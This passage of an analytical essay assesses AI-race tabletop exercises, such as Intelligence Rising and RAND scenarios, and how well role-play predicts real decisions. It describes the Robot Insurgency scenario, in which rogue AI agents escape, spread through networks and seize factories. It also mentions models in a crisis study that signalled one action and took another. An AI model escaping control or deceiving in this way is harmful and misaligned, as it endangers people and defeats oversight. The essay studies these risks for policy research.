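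The players who worried most about safety recommended seeking an understanding with China, which would have made stopping easier, even if the United States lost some of its advantage. Those who worried more about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured an aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. A developer that had promised to pause could therefore meet support or resistance, depending on whose view prevailed.

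The players also had to decide whether to believe the company. Suppose officials initially think there is a 10% chance that it has AGI. A company that had AGI would certainly ask for support, while one that did not would ask with a probability of 30%, because the money would be useful anyway. After hearing the request, officials should put the chance that the company has AGI at:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.27

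Suppose the government has its own test, which every real AGI passes but only 5% of other systems do. If the company's system passes, the probability that it is AGI rises to about 88%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the players wanted the government to be able to assess AI developments itself.

A person playing the company could have made this problem harder by bluffing, refusing an inspection or threatening to sell the technology elsewhere. In RAND's format, the officials question an expert with no stake in the answer, whereas in a real crisis they would probably have to question the executives asking for the money.

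### When the dangerous AI is already loose

The Robot Insurgency scenario starts when a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's computer networks and have begun to take over factories.

Players in all four sessions wanted to shut down infected machines but noted that the government would need help from the companies that built and operated them, some of which were foreign. They also wanted to analyse the rogue AI quickly. Many observed that most AI talent works in the private sector, so the government might need partnerships with AI developers. In two sessions, players raised security and civil rights concerns about requiring manufacturers to build shutdown switches into their products.

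Some players in every session also argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against attacks like this one, and wanted plans for developing and deploying it rapidly. The committee might therefore ask a developer both to help shut down dangerous systems and to build new ones faster, even if the developer's own rules required a pause after such an incident.

The scenario has no role for the developer whose agents escaped, although that company might hold the most important information. In the first turn, players debated whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI had attacked them. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war and might require military moves around Taiwan, while a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China. A developer that recognised its own model could have resolved the question early, or stayed silent to avoid blame while the committee moved closer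 to war. With a developer player, the exercise could have tested which a company would do.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. Officials in the exercise debated whether it would be more effective to restrict AI models or to go after the particular groups trying to misuse them.

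### European cabinets and a national champion

A government may find it harder to act against a developer it helped build. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested this with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members facing a wave of cyberattacks.

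Criminals were carrying out the attacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had received public money and political support. Acting against the developer meant admitting government failure and accepting the economic damage. The officials also had no reliable way to assess the model, so they depended on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased risk assessments.

The designers wrote this dependence into the scenario, so it does not show how much a real developer would withhold. The officials' proposed remedy is more informative. They wanted regular information from developers, and thought that public funding and government contracts would give them the leverage to get it. They also wanted agreed thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, because without them they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Governments, like developers,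 may need to decide in advance what will trigger a response.

In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government lost the leverage it had in the first turn, because restricting FlowGPT would no longer keep the capability away from criminals. A developer in that position could argue that its promise to withhold a dangerous model had become pointless. Nobody in the exercise played the developer, so nobody made that argument.

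### Giving business a role

RAND has also run a Business and Civil Society scenario, in which players took the roles of leaders from both sectors. Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a discussion page about the exercises, does not identify the businesses, which could be companies that build AI or companies that use it, such as banks. The scenario can't count as evidence about frontier developers without a list of its roles and decisions.

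In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) draw on interviews, earlier research and five RAND tabletop exercises. They suggest that frontier developers keep a separate risk function, set formal routes for escalating concerns and document their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Large customers, investors and insurers could influence developers by rewarding those that do this.

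Such rewards could solve the free-rider problem in the earlier example, where extra safety research cost each company 0.3 and both skipped it. If customers gave a careful company extra business worth 0.15, its net cost would fall to 0.15. Each company would then gain by doing the research, even if its rival skipped it. Intelligence Rising has no teams of customers or insurers, so the facilitator has to introduce any pressure from them.

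In *No Man's Land*, a game from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, five of the eight players play chief executives of American AI companies, according to the firm's page on the game. The others play a congressional liaison, a budget director and a defence official. In the scenario, a comedian has won the presidency by promising to replace every federal worker with AI. The players must weigh safety research against better technology, and competition against cooperation. Lux Capital designed the game for a group of military officers, elected representatives, technology executives and policymakers who met in February 2024. Its page does not report any results.

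The designs differ most in who makes the company's decisions:

| Exercise | Who decides for the AI company | What the company can do when officials apply pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | A team of players | Accept, refuse, bargain or hide its work |
| AI 2027 exercise | Players in separate leadership and safety roles | Accept, refuse, bargain or hide its work, possibly on advice from the AI |
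| Two Moonshots | The scenario's designers | Make one scripted request for support |
| Robot Insurgency | Nobody | Nothing, although players discuss working with AI companies |
| European exercises | The scenario's designers | Share only what the script allows |
| *No Man's Land* | Five players, each running a company | Negotiate with officials and compete with four other companies |

A company that appears only in a briefing cannot refuse, bargain or hide anything, so the RAND exercises provide evidence of what officials want from developers but not of whether developers would agree. Intelligence Rising provides some evidence of both, though its government players are often not officials.

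The number of companies matters too. Suppose the government wants an AI company to build autonomous weapons, and each company independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The government would fail 80% of the time if it could ask only one company, but only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵) if it could ask five. A game with a single American company may therefore exaggerate how much one refusal can achieve, unless the facilitator lets companies that no one is playing take the contract.

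## Who plays the lab leaders and how much it matters

In 43 Intelligence Rising games, no team delayed a finished system over imminent safety concerns. AI companies arranged only four of those games, and students, trainees, conference-goers and policy groups played most of the others. How useful their decisions are as evidence about AI executives depends partly on how differently an executive would behave in the same role.

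### The participant record

Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort the games by the kind of group that played:

| Group | Games |
|---|---|
| University courses | 7 |
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 5 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Some games were held at conferences for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. These games brought together 20 to 60 strangers. The other games usually had 8 to 12 players from an existing group, with two or three on each team. Groups heard about the game by word of mouth, and players tended to be young, well educated, affluent and from Europe or North America.

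Many players knew a lot about AI. In at least 10 games, more than half worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training to do so, and 14 more included at least a couple of people from either group. The facilitators therefore count at least 39 games with some expert participants. This count is generous because it includes trainees, and because two experts in a group of ten could both have played governments. A specialist in AI regulation may also know little about how a company decides to release a product.

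### The four AI-company games

The AI-company games would be the most informative about developers, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report the results of these games separately, name the companies, or give the players' jobs. The players could have been executives at a leading developer or engineers at a small start-up. Some of them must have played governments.

These games took place between May 2021 and May 2023, before any developer had published a frontier safety framework.

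The finding that no team delayed includes these four games, but four games are weak evidence by themselves. Even if all eight company teams in them had faced the choice, and each had a 31% chance of delaying, there would still have been a 5% chance that none did. If only one team per game faced the choice, each could have had a 53% chance of delaying, and there would still have been about a 5% chance of no delays. The four games are therefore compatible with AI company staff being much more cautious than the other players, or just as willing to deploy.

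### How background affected play

The facilitators noticed that players with technical AI backgrounds often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. A company team of engineers might therefore spend a turn advancing along the technology tree when a team of policy analysts would have negotiated. The facilitators give no counts. They also do not say how players got their roles, so the pattern could partly reflect engineers choosing to play companies.

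Knowing about AI is also different from knowing how to run an AI company. Players in the early tests understood that job less well than a president's. Avin and colleagues tried several ways to prepare people for their roles. Before some of the freeform games, for example, the facilitator met each player for 15 to 30 minutes to develop the character.

Later players portrayed their characters more confidently, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that confidence made the portrayals more accurate. Even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Portrayals of an AI company's leaders are probably even less reliable, because presidents make many of their decisions in public, while outsiders rarely see how those leaders argue about a release.

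Players also often resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators thought this might be a realistic view of markets or a failure to imagine something unfamiliar. Either way, a real executive who believed a company could become that powerful would see more to gain from winning than these players did.

Playing a role can change how people think. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people given the same data made different forecasts depending on the role they were playing. A player who worries about AI might start to reason like a competitive executive after a few hours in the role, which would make the player's background matter less.

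### More cautious or more reckless than an executive

Safety-minded players are probably more cautious than the average AI executive. Many people in the effective altruism community work directly on AI risk. If even groups like these refused to delay, executives who worry less would presumably refuse too, so this bias would strengthen the finding.

Players may also be more reckless than executives because their mistakes have no lasting consequences. Nobody will sue them over a disaster in the game, and their imaginary employees will not resign or talk to the press unless the facilitator says so. This bias would weaken the finding, but players also lack some pressures that would push a real executive towards deployment. A company needs revenue to pay its staff and satisfy its investors, while a player can delay a product without laying anybody off.

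A simple rule helps to show when the lack of real consequences matters. Suppose that waiting reduces the chance of disaster by g and the company's chance of winning by h. Let D be how bad the leader considers a disaster, and W how valuable the leader considers winning. The leader should wait if:

g × D > h × W

For example, if g is 0.3 and h is 0.15, the leader should wait as long as a disaster is more than half as bad as winning is good. A game shrinks both D and W, because nobody actually dies or becomes rich. If it shrinks them in the same proportion, the decision does not change. Players become more reckless than executives only if the game shrinks D by a larger proportion than W.

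That seems likely in a game that ends with a winner, because players can enjoy beating the other teams but never experience the disaster. However, safety-minded players start with a higher D, so the two biases could cancel out or either could dominate. The experts who played in Paris also kept racing, which suggests that racing is not limited to students. But they had no more at stake than the students did, so their session doesn't show which bias is larger.

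### A race between strangers

An online experiment suggests that players' temperaments may matter less than what their rivals do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Each played a company in a race against one other person:

1. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe by 1.5 steps.
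2. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Against a rival who chose Safe, for instance, it earned 2.4 units of experimental currency instead of 1.
3. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.
4. The company in front won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they tied.
5. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk grew with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

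Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Each player's attitude to risk, measured beforehand using a choice between gambles, did not significantly predict how often the player chose Unsafe.

The rival's previous move was a better predictor of a player's next choice. When the companies were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Falling behind also seemed to encourage Unsafe choices, though the evidence was weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, so both results need confirmation.

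The payoffs may explain why attitudes to risk mattered so little. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and earns 110.4 units, with a 10% risk of losing them, so the expected payoff is about 99. Even a fairly cautious person might accept that gamble, and a rival who notices the move has good reason to copy it.

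If AI executives face incentives this strong, replacing them with students might not change the results much. But the experiment compared online recruits only with each other, and executives could differ from them in much more than their attitude to risk. A setback in the experiment also harmed only the player who suffered it. In Intelligence Rising, everyone shares the danger, so a player who cares about other people has more reason to hold back.

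### Language models as substitute players

Language models could play thousands of sessions at little cost, and this would make up for the shortage of executives if the models behaved like executives. Researchers have compared models with human players, including security experts, business students and online recruits.

In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams played advisers to the American president during a crisis near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated similar teams, with 80 games for each setup. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate. These models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

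Newer models still differ from human players in long scenarios. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models from early 2026 with groups of MBA students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, depending on the model, and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' about 17% to 33% of the time.

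Part of that fall may come from the experiment's design. The students discussed the first round's results before choosing again, whereas under the published prompt each model gave its choices for both rounds in one reply. Agreement was highest in a single-round simulation of an American wildfire, where the roles included Amazon and a joint team for Google and Microsoft. Those companies were responding to a natural disaster, not racing to build AI, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would play a lab leader under competitive pressure.

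The models usually cited stability and cooperation to justify their choices. Such explanations may be a poor guide to what a model will do. Solopova and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne in which models playing rival leaders in a nuclear crisis signalled one action and took another. A game about safety pacts would therefore need to record both what the models promised and what they did.

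### Models playing AI companies

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the developer games. In it, language models played the same company race as Fernández Domingos and Han's recruits. Over the first five rounds, the humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A researcher could therefore make AI companies look careful or reckless by choosing a different model.

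GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but a model can have a similar average to people and still play differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns. The humans produced all 11, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two. Replacing 40 different executives with 40 copies of one model might therefore remove much of the variety in play.

Instructions about a player's character also affect models in ways that do not match people:

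| Players | Difference in character | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Models in Lamparth and colleagues' crisis | All "strict pacifists" or all "aggressive sociopaths" | No significant difference |
| Models in Pham and colleagues' race | Lowest or highest of six levels of risk-taking | Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points |
| Humans in the same race | Most or least averse to risk when tested beforehand | About 5 percentage points, within the margin of error |

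The 2024 models practically ignored the descriptions, while the 2026 models treated them almost as orders. The tasks differed too, so progress in AI may not explain the whole change. Either way, telling a model to act like a cautious chief executive would mostly measure how it interprets "cautious".

A model can also play plausibly without understanding the game. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The researchers did not run this test on the other models, and stronger ones might do much better.

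Wording also mattered. When the game's story was about technology companies, the Qwen model never chose Unsafe at any of the three risk levels. With other stories and the same rules, it chose Unsafe up to about a third of the time. A model's restraint in one version of an AI race could depend on the story rather than the incentives.

### Testing staff, outsiders and models on the same decision

None of these experiments put AI company staff and outsiders through the same scenario. A proper test would give both groups, and several language models, the same briefing, rival and odds that the finished system is safe, and would assign roles at random within each group. If AI company staff raced when they played companies but not when they played governments, the role would explain more of their behaviour than their background would.

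The staff would need to include people who make release decisions, since an engineer may know no more than a student about the pressures on a chief executive. Participants would also need anonymity, because employees might act more cautiously if they expected their employer or the public to learn their choices. To test the effect of real stakes, the organisers could pay some players for winning and take money away after a disaster. If those players delayed releases more often than unpaid ones, the usual unpaid games probably make people too reckless.

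Testing whether AI company staff play differently from outsiders would take many full games. If outsiders delayed 10% of the time and staff 30%, researchers would need about 62 company teams from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With two company teams per session, that would take 62 sessions. The Intelligence Rising facilitators ran 43 in almost four years.

Pham and colleagues used a simpler method, asking their models for a new decision at a recorded moment in a game without playing out what followed. Organisers could do the same with people, taking the moment just before a team deploys RTAI and asking hundreds of them separately whether they would wait. They could also ask each person for the lowest chance of safety at which they would deploy, which is more informative than a yes or no.

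People who join at the last moment would not have spent hours competing with the other teams, so they might find it easier to wait. Researchers could measure that difference by running a smaller number of full games. They could also try out many versions of the briefing beforehand on models that had passed a test on the rules, then use the executives' limited time on the versions most likely to matter.

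## How well role-play has predicted real decisions

Even if AI executives played every company role, they might choose differently in a game than at work. Nobody can yet compare a game about radically transformative AI with the real event, but researchers have compared role-play with the outcomes of ordinary disputes. They had people act out real conflicts and counted how often the players reached the same decision as the real parties.

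### Students against game theorists

Most of this research comes from Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting. (Armstrong is not the co-author of the mathematical model of an AI race.) Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested three methods on six real conflicts. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, kept five of them and added three more. A typical role-play went like this:

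1. Each participant, usually a university student, read about one role, such as a union negotiator, and then a disguised description of the conflict.
2. The participants met in character and improvised, often for 30 to 60 minutes, until they agreed or ran out of time.
3. They matched their decision to one of three to six listed options. If they had not agreed, they chose the decision they thought they would have reached.

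Other students read the same material and simply predicted the outcome, as did experts in game theory. Averaged over the eight conflicts, the role-players were right twice as often as either group:

| Conflict | Random choice | Students predicting | Game theorists predicting | Students acting it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
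| American football players and team owners negotiate pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker asks a supermarket chain to sell its goods | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| A telephone company tries to buy a smaller one | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company managers argue over building new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria approach war over river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
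| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |
| **Number of forecasts** | – | 354 | 101 | 105 |

The role-players predicted more accurately than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. When Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate they expected each group to be, their median guesses favored the game theorists, at 50% to the role-players' 40%.

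A single session was still wrong 38% of the time. The most common decision across all sessions on a conflict was right for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. One dramatic session, like the one in Paris that TIME reported, is therefore a much weaker guide than a pattern across many sessions.

The benefit seems to come from acting the conflict out with other people. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked naval postgraduates and undergraduates to imagine themselves in the parties' roles and predict decisions in nine conflicts. They were right 31% and 33% of the time, close to the 28% expected by chance, while groups who acted out the roles were right 60% of the time. Expertise did not make up for the missing interaction, since experts who relied on their own judgement did little better than novices in Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting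 decisions in conflicts*. An AI executive's sincere opinion about what the company would do in a crisis may be a poor forecast for the same reason.

### A drug company's board

*Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) describes the case closest to a developer's decision about a dangerous product. Green dropped it from the later comparison because the opposing side was not present. Groups in 12 countries played the board of Upjohn, an American drug company, after medical scientists had unanimously concluded that its drug Panalba should come off the market. Each board had 45 minutes to choose one of five responses, from recalling and destroying the drug to selling it as hard as possible while fighting a ban in the courts and in politics.

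None of the 83 role-played boards withdrew the drug, and 76% chose to fight the ban, as Upjohn had done. Of 64 people, mostly economists, who were asked to predict Upjohn's decision, only 34% got it right. When 71 people were asked what they would do as individuals, only 2% chose to fight, so the players were probably not unusually ruthless.

Group discussion mattered as well as the role. Armstrong cites an experiment by Brief and colleagues in which 44 people imagined being a board member who could not attend the meeting and had to vote in writing. 39% voted to withdraw the drug, but when participants met as boards, no board withdrew it. Asking hundreds of people separately whether they would delay deploying an AI system could therefore make developers look more cautious than they are. Researchers who use that cheaper method should have some people answer in teams.

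The Panalba result has limits as a precedent. All 83 groups were predicting one decision by one company, so their results cannot show how often companies withdraw dangerous products. Armstrong also invented some details to make the case more extreme, after Upjohn refused to answer questions. This was also the only conflict where game theorists did better than role-players, by 84% to 76%. The board had no opponent to react to, so anyone who assumed it would protect its profits could work out the answer. The decision to deploy in Intelligence Rising is similar, because the rules already reward deployment. The games add evidence that real people in a group follow such incentives even after a warning.

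### Objections to the experiments

Researchers who look for interesting conflicts may choose ones with surprising endings, which would make ordinary predictions look bad. Armstrong acknowledges this risk, and the early results show signs of it. Across the first five conflicts, including Panalba, people predicted the outcome correctly 16% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. A score below chance suggests the cases were misleading.

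Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, replies that role-play reduced errors by about half both in the three conflicts that were easiest to predict and in the three hardest. Leaving out any one conflict did not change the overall result. These checks make it less likely that a few unusual cases produced the advantage, but they cannot show that the conflicts were typical. Green accepts that eight conflicts is a small sample.

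The list of options is a more serious problem for anyone applying the results to AI. For six of the eight conflicts, researchers wrote the list after the dispute ended. A list written with hindsight always includes the actual outcome and may leave out outcomes that seemed just as likely at the time. The football dispute is an exception. Six of ten role-plays ended in a strike, and Armstrong published that prediction in a newspaper before the players went on strike in 1982. Green called for more tests on unresolved conflicts.

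Green and Armstrong also expected role-play to forecast best, and they did much of the research themselves. Armstrong argues that participants care more about looking good than about pleasing the experimenter, which should have helped the game theorists because they knew Green would publish their names. He also invites people who favour game theory to repeat the work. In 2005, Green could find no comparison of these methods by anyone else. Green also found no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models, so the results do not show that role-play is better than a mathematical model like RAND's.

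Intelligence Rising differs from the conflicts in these experiments in several ways:

| | Green's eight conflicts | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|
| Sides | Usually two | Four teams, plus everyone the facilitator plays |
| Period covered | The end of one dispute | Ten to fourteen years |
| Possible decisions | Three to six, listed in advance | Anything the players think of |
| Background facts | Accounts of a real situation | Designers' assumptions about future AI |
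| Real decision | Known | Not yet made |

Armstrong expects role-play to work best when two parties in conflict face a large change. The AI race involves both conflict and a large change, which Avin and colleagues cite in arguing for role-play. But the game has more than two parties, and each extra turn is another chance for it to diverge from what would really happen. If each of five successive decisions had a 62% chance of matching reality, all five would match only about 9% of the time.

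### Insight without prediction

Military wargamers often claim less for their games than Green and Armstrong do for role-play. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Rubel, then chair of the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, argues that a wargame can never be truly predictive because countless chance events outside any one commander's control affect a war, so even the right decision does not guarantee success. Rubel uses John Hanley's scale of how much is unknown about a problem to explain why people still play wargames. Someone searching for a submarine may know the odds that it is in each area. In a contest between known opponents, the result depends on what each side chooses to do. In the most uncertain problems, people do not understand the situation well enough to list the possible choices or their effects.

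Rubel puts much of warfare in that last group, and argues that only games can shed light on some of its problems. The race to build advanced AI belongs there too, so the designers of the AI games had to fill the gaps with their own beliefs. A different early choice can also change the rest of a game, which is a good reason not to treat any single storyline as a forecast.

Rubel calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative". It can reveal possibilities and suggest what might cause what, but people must use judgement when applying it. *Wargaming for Innovation* (Rubel, 2019) adds that games can reveal incentives to act or not to act. Rubel also warns about "game artifacts", which are flaws in the simulation that distort cause and effect, such as an umpire looking up a result in the wrong table. The pressure to deploy on the last turn of Intelligence Rising is arguably a game artifact.

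Rubel treats what players actually do in a game as stronger evidence than what they only imagine. When officers commanding imaginary ships pass orders between rooms, their communication is real, so researchers can study it much as they would an experiment. Players in an AI game likewise really persuade, mistrust and give in to one another, even though the profits and deaths are imaginary. What happens inside a company team is therefore better evidence than what the game's AI does after deployment.

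Players also risk nothing. Rubel quotes Admiral Arleigh Burke's view that nobody can duplicate the strain on a commander in combat. Two experiments that Armstrong reviews suggest that this sometimes matters less than one might expect:

- **Juries.** Some juries believed that their verdict would decide a real case of academic misconduct, while others knew that it would not. One of the 12 "real" juries found the defendant guilty, and none of the mock juries did.
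- **Obedience.** In Stanley Milgram's famous experiment, 65% of people obeyed every order to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. When 30 people acted out the experiment, 80% obeyed fully. Psychology students had predicted 1%.

The people who acted out Milgram's experiment came much closer to its actual results than the students who tried to predict them, but they were more willing to do harm than the participants who thought the shocks were real. That fits the worry that players in AI games are more reckless than real executives. The stakes in both experiments were far lower than those of deploying a dangerous AI system.

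### The Sigma games and the problem of famous successes

American officials played the Sigma games between 1962 and 1967 to explore what might happen in Vietnam. The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* covers a game in April 1964 with three teams of about 15 players. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that in the games, bombing repeatedly failed to make North Vietnam give up and the United States became stuck in a long war, despite changes in players, scenarios and rules. A speaker in a Hoover Institution discussion says the first 1964 game pointed to more than 500,000 American soldiers in Southeast Asia, a level the real deployment later reached.

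*1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, a press account, describes a game in which General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam. His team responded to American bombing by sending more troops south. The American team kept bombing anyway, and the game ended with South Vietnam worse off than ever. The players anticipated how both governments would behave, including that Washington would persist with a failing policy.

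The Vietnam games' forecasts were less complete than their reputation suggests. In 1966, the organisers thought the American team was underestimating how much public opinion might matter. The game with Wheeler stopped while the bombing was still going on, so it did not predict the American withdrawal in 1973 or the fall of South Vietnam in 1975. The Hoover Institution credits the games with accurately predicting the dates of the start of the bombing campaign and the marine landing at Da Nang. But some of the players were senior officials in a government already planning to bomb, so those dates may partly reflect inside knowledge. Most AI games have few players with comparable knowledge of a developer's plans.

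General Curtis LeMay and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara rejected the results. LeMay complained that the games gave air power too little weight, and McNamara thought they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. Ford writes in *The US Decision to Go Big* that policymakers ignored wargame results that did not support their enthusiasm for bombing. The war proved LeMay wrong about bombing, but his objection to the method was reasonable, because the main question was whether bombing would work and the organisers' judgement helped determine the answer. An AI executive could object in the same way to a game whose designers had decided how dangerous AI would be.

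People remember the Sigma games because they turned out to be right. If 40 serious wargames each had a 20% chance of matching later events by luck, about eight would match, and historians would probably write about those eight. The same caution applies to Green's story about Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. Its executives played the managers of rival companies in a new market, found the behaviour in the role-play unbelievable and ignored it. One of the company's managers later said that the exercise had foretold the future. People would have had little reason to tell Green about a role-play that got the market wrong.

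Starting in 1908, Washington and Lee University ran mock conventions to predict whom the American party out of power would nominate for president. Participants represented many states, interest groups and politicians. Armstrong reports the complete record through 1984, in which the conventions chose the right candidate 13 times out of 18. In the 12 contests that also had an opinion poll, the conventions did no better than the polls, and each was right eight times.

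### Why 43 games are not 43 independent trials

No delay occurred in any of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, but this does not set an upper limit on how often real developers would delay, because the games were not independent trials in which one representative developer faced the choice. If they had been, the result would put the true rate of delay below about 7% with 95% confidence, or below about 16% if only the 17 games with documentation forms count.

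Three people ran all the games. If a facilitator's way of offering a delay influences the answer, that person's games will tend to turn out alike, and each extra game adds less information. Statisticians can approximate this by dividing the number of games by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of games per facilitator and ρ measures how similar those games are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (always the same). With 43 games split evenly among three facilitators, m is about 14.3:

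| Similarity, ρ | Equivalent number of independent games | Upper limit on the rate of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 26 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 23% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

Nobody has measured ρ for these games. The calculation also treats the three facilitators as independent, although they designed the game together and shared what they learned.

The players were similar to one another, which further reduces the independent evidence, and any limit would apply only to people like them. The evidence is also weaker because it relies on the facilitators' memories. If they had only a 70% chance of remembering and reporting a delay, the 7% limit would rise to about 10% and the 23% limit to about 32%.

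All the games also used the same core rules, a problem that playing more games would not solve. If the rules make waiting pointless, a thousand games would measure the effect of those rules precisely but still be weak evidence about a company that faces different incentives. Armstrong recommends running about ten role-plays, five with one description of the situation and five with another, and adding more if the results differ. By that standard, Intelligence Rising has been played plenty of times but with too little variation.

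There are also far fewer checks against reality than games. The 83 Panalba boards provide one check, and Green's 105 role-plays provide eight. The most common role-play decision matched the real one in seven of those eight conflicts, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate from 47% to over 99%. Intelligence Rising cannot add to this count until a real developer faces a decision its players have faced.

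### From possible to likely

A single session can show that an outcome is possible, as long as the outcome does not depend on an implausible ruling by the facilitator. For example, the collapse of the Singapore Agreement shows how a company might break a pact that its own government helped to negotiate. Someone drafting a real pact can plan for such a breach without knowing how likely it is.

To show that a behavior recurs under given rules, researchers need many sessions and a record that includes the exceptions. The evidence for players' refusal to delay meets this standard, at least for players, facilitators and rewards like those in the 43 games. Further games with new facilitators, a different description of the situation and a random ending would show whether the refusal depends on those conditions.

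To claim that real developers are likely to act as the players did, we need evidence from outside the game. Green's experiments provide some for disputes between two parties, and the Panalba case provides some for a company deciding whether to withdraw a profitable product. Neither tested a race between several companies and governments over many years. The players' refusal to delay is therefore a good reason to suspect that a real developer would also refuse, but the games can't show how likely that is.

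## Rehearsals that AI developers run on their own safety rules

In a drill, a company's own staff practise carrying out its actual safety procedures, so nobody has to imagine how an AI executive thinks. A drill about dangerous training runs might begin with a fake test result. Staff would report it through the usual channels, managers would decide what to do, and engineers would stop a training job.

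Most drills leave out the competition that makes it hard to stop work. In the game Intelligence Rising, a company that waits may fall behind a rival, but in an ordinary drill no rival gains anything and work soon resumes. Such a drill can show whether staff know how to stop, but not whether managers would order a stop on weak evidence when it would disrupt important work.

### OpenAI's yearly safety drills

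OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) recommended a safety drill at least once a year. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts from across the company, would call for the drills, and the team that tests models for dangerous abilities would manage them. OpenAI wanted staff to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to work out default responses to foreseeable ones.

OpenAI said preparation would include working out how to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture". This is close to what the wargames examine, because a drill that included business pressure would give leaders a reason not to stop. But OpenAI set no scenario or pass mark for the drills and did not promise to publish the results.

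The framework's two worked examples contain no such pressure, since no competitor appears in either one and nobody objects. In one, staff discover a better way of prompting a model and forecast that the next model will reach "critical" cyber abilities within six months. The advisory group accepts the evidence, the chief executive agrees, the board does not overrule them, and development waits for safeguards. The process goes just as smoothly in the other example, which is about a highly persuasive model.

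A realistic drill at OpenAI would have needed the chief executive, because safety staff had no power to refuse a pause. The advisory group could only recommend one, a step OpenAI called a last resort. The company's leadership made the final decision and could act without the group, and the board could reverse leadership's decision.

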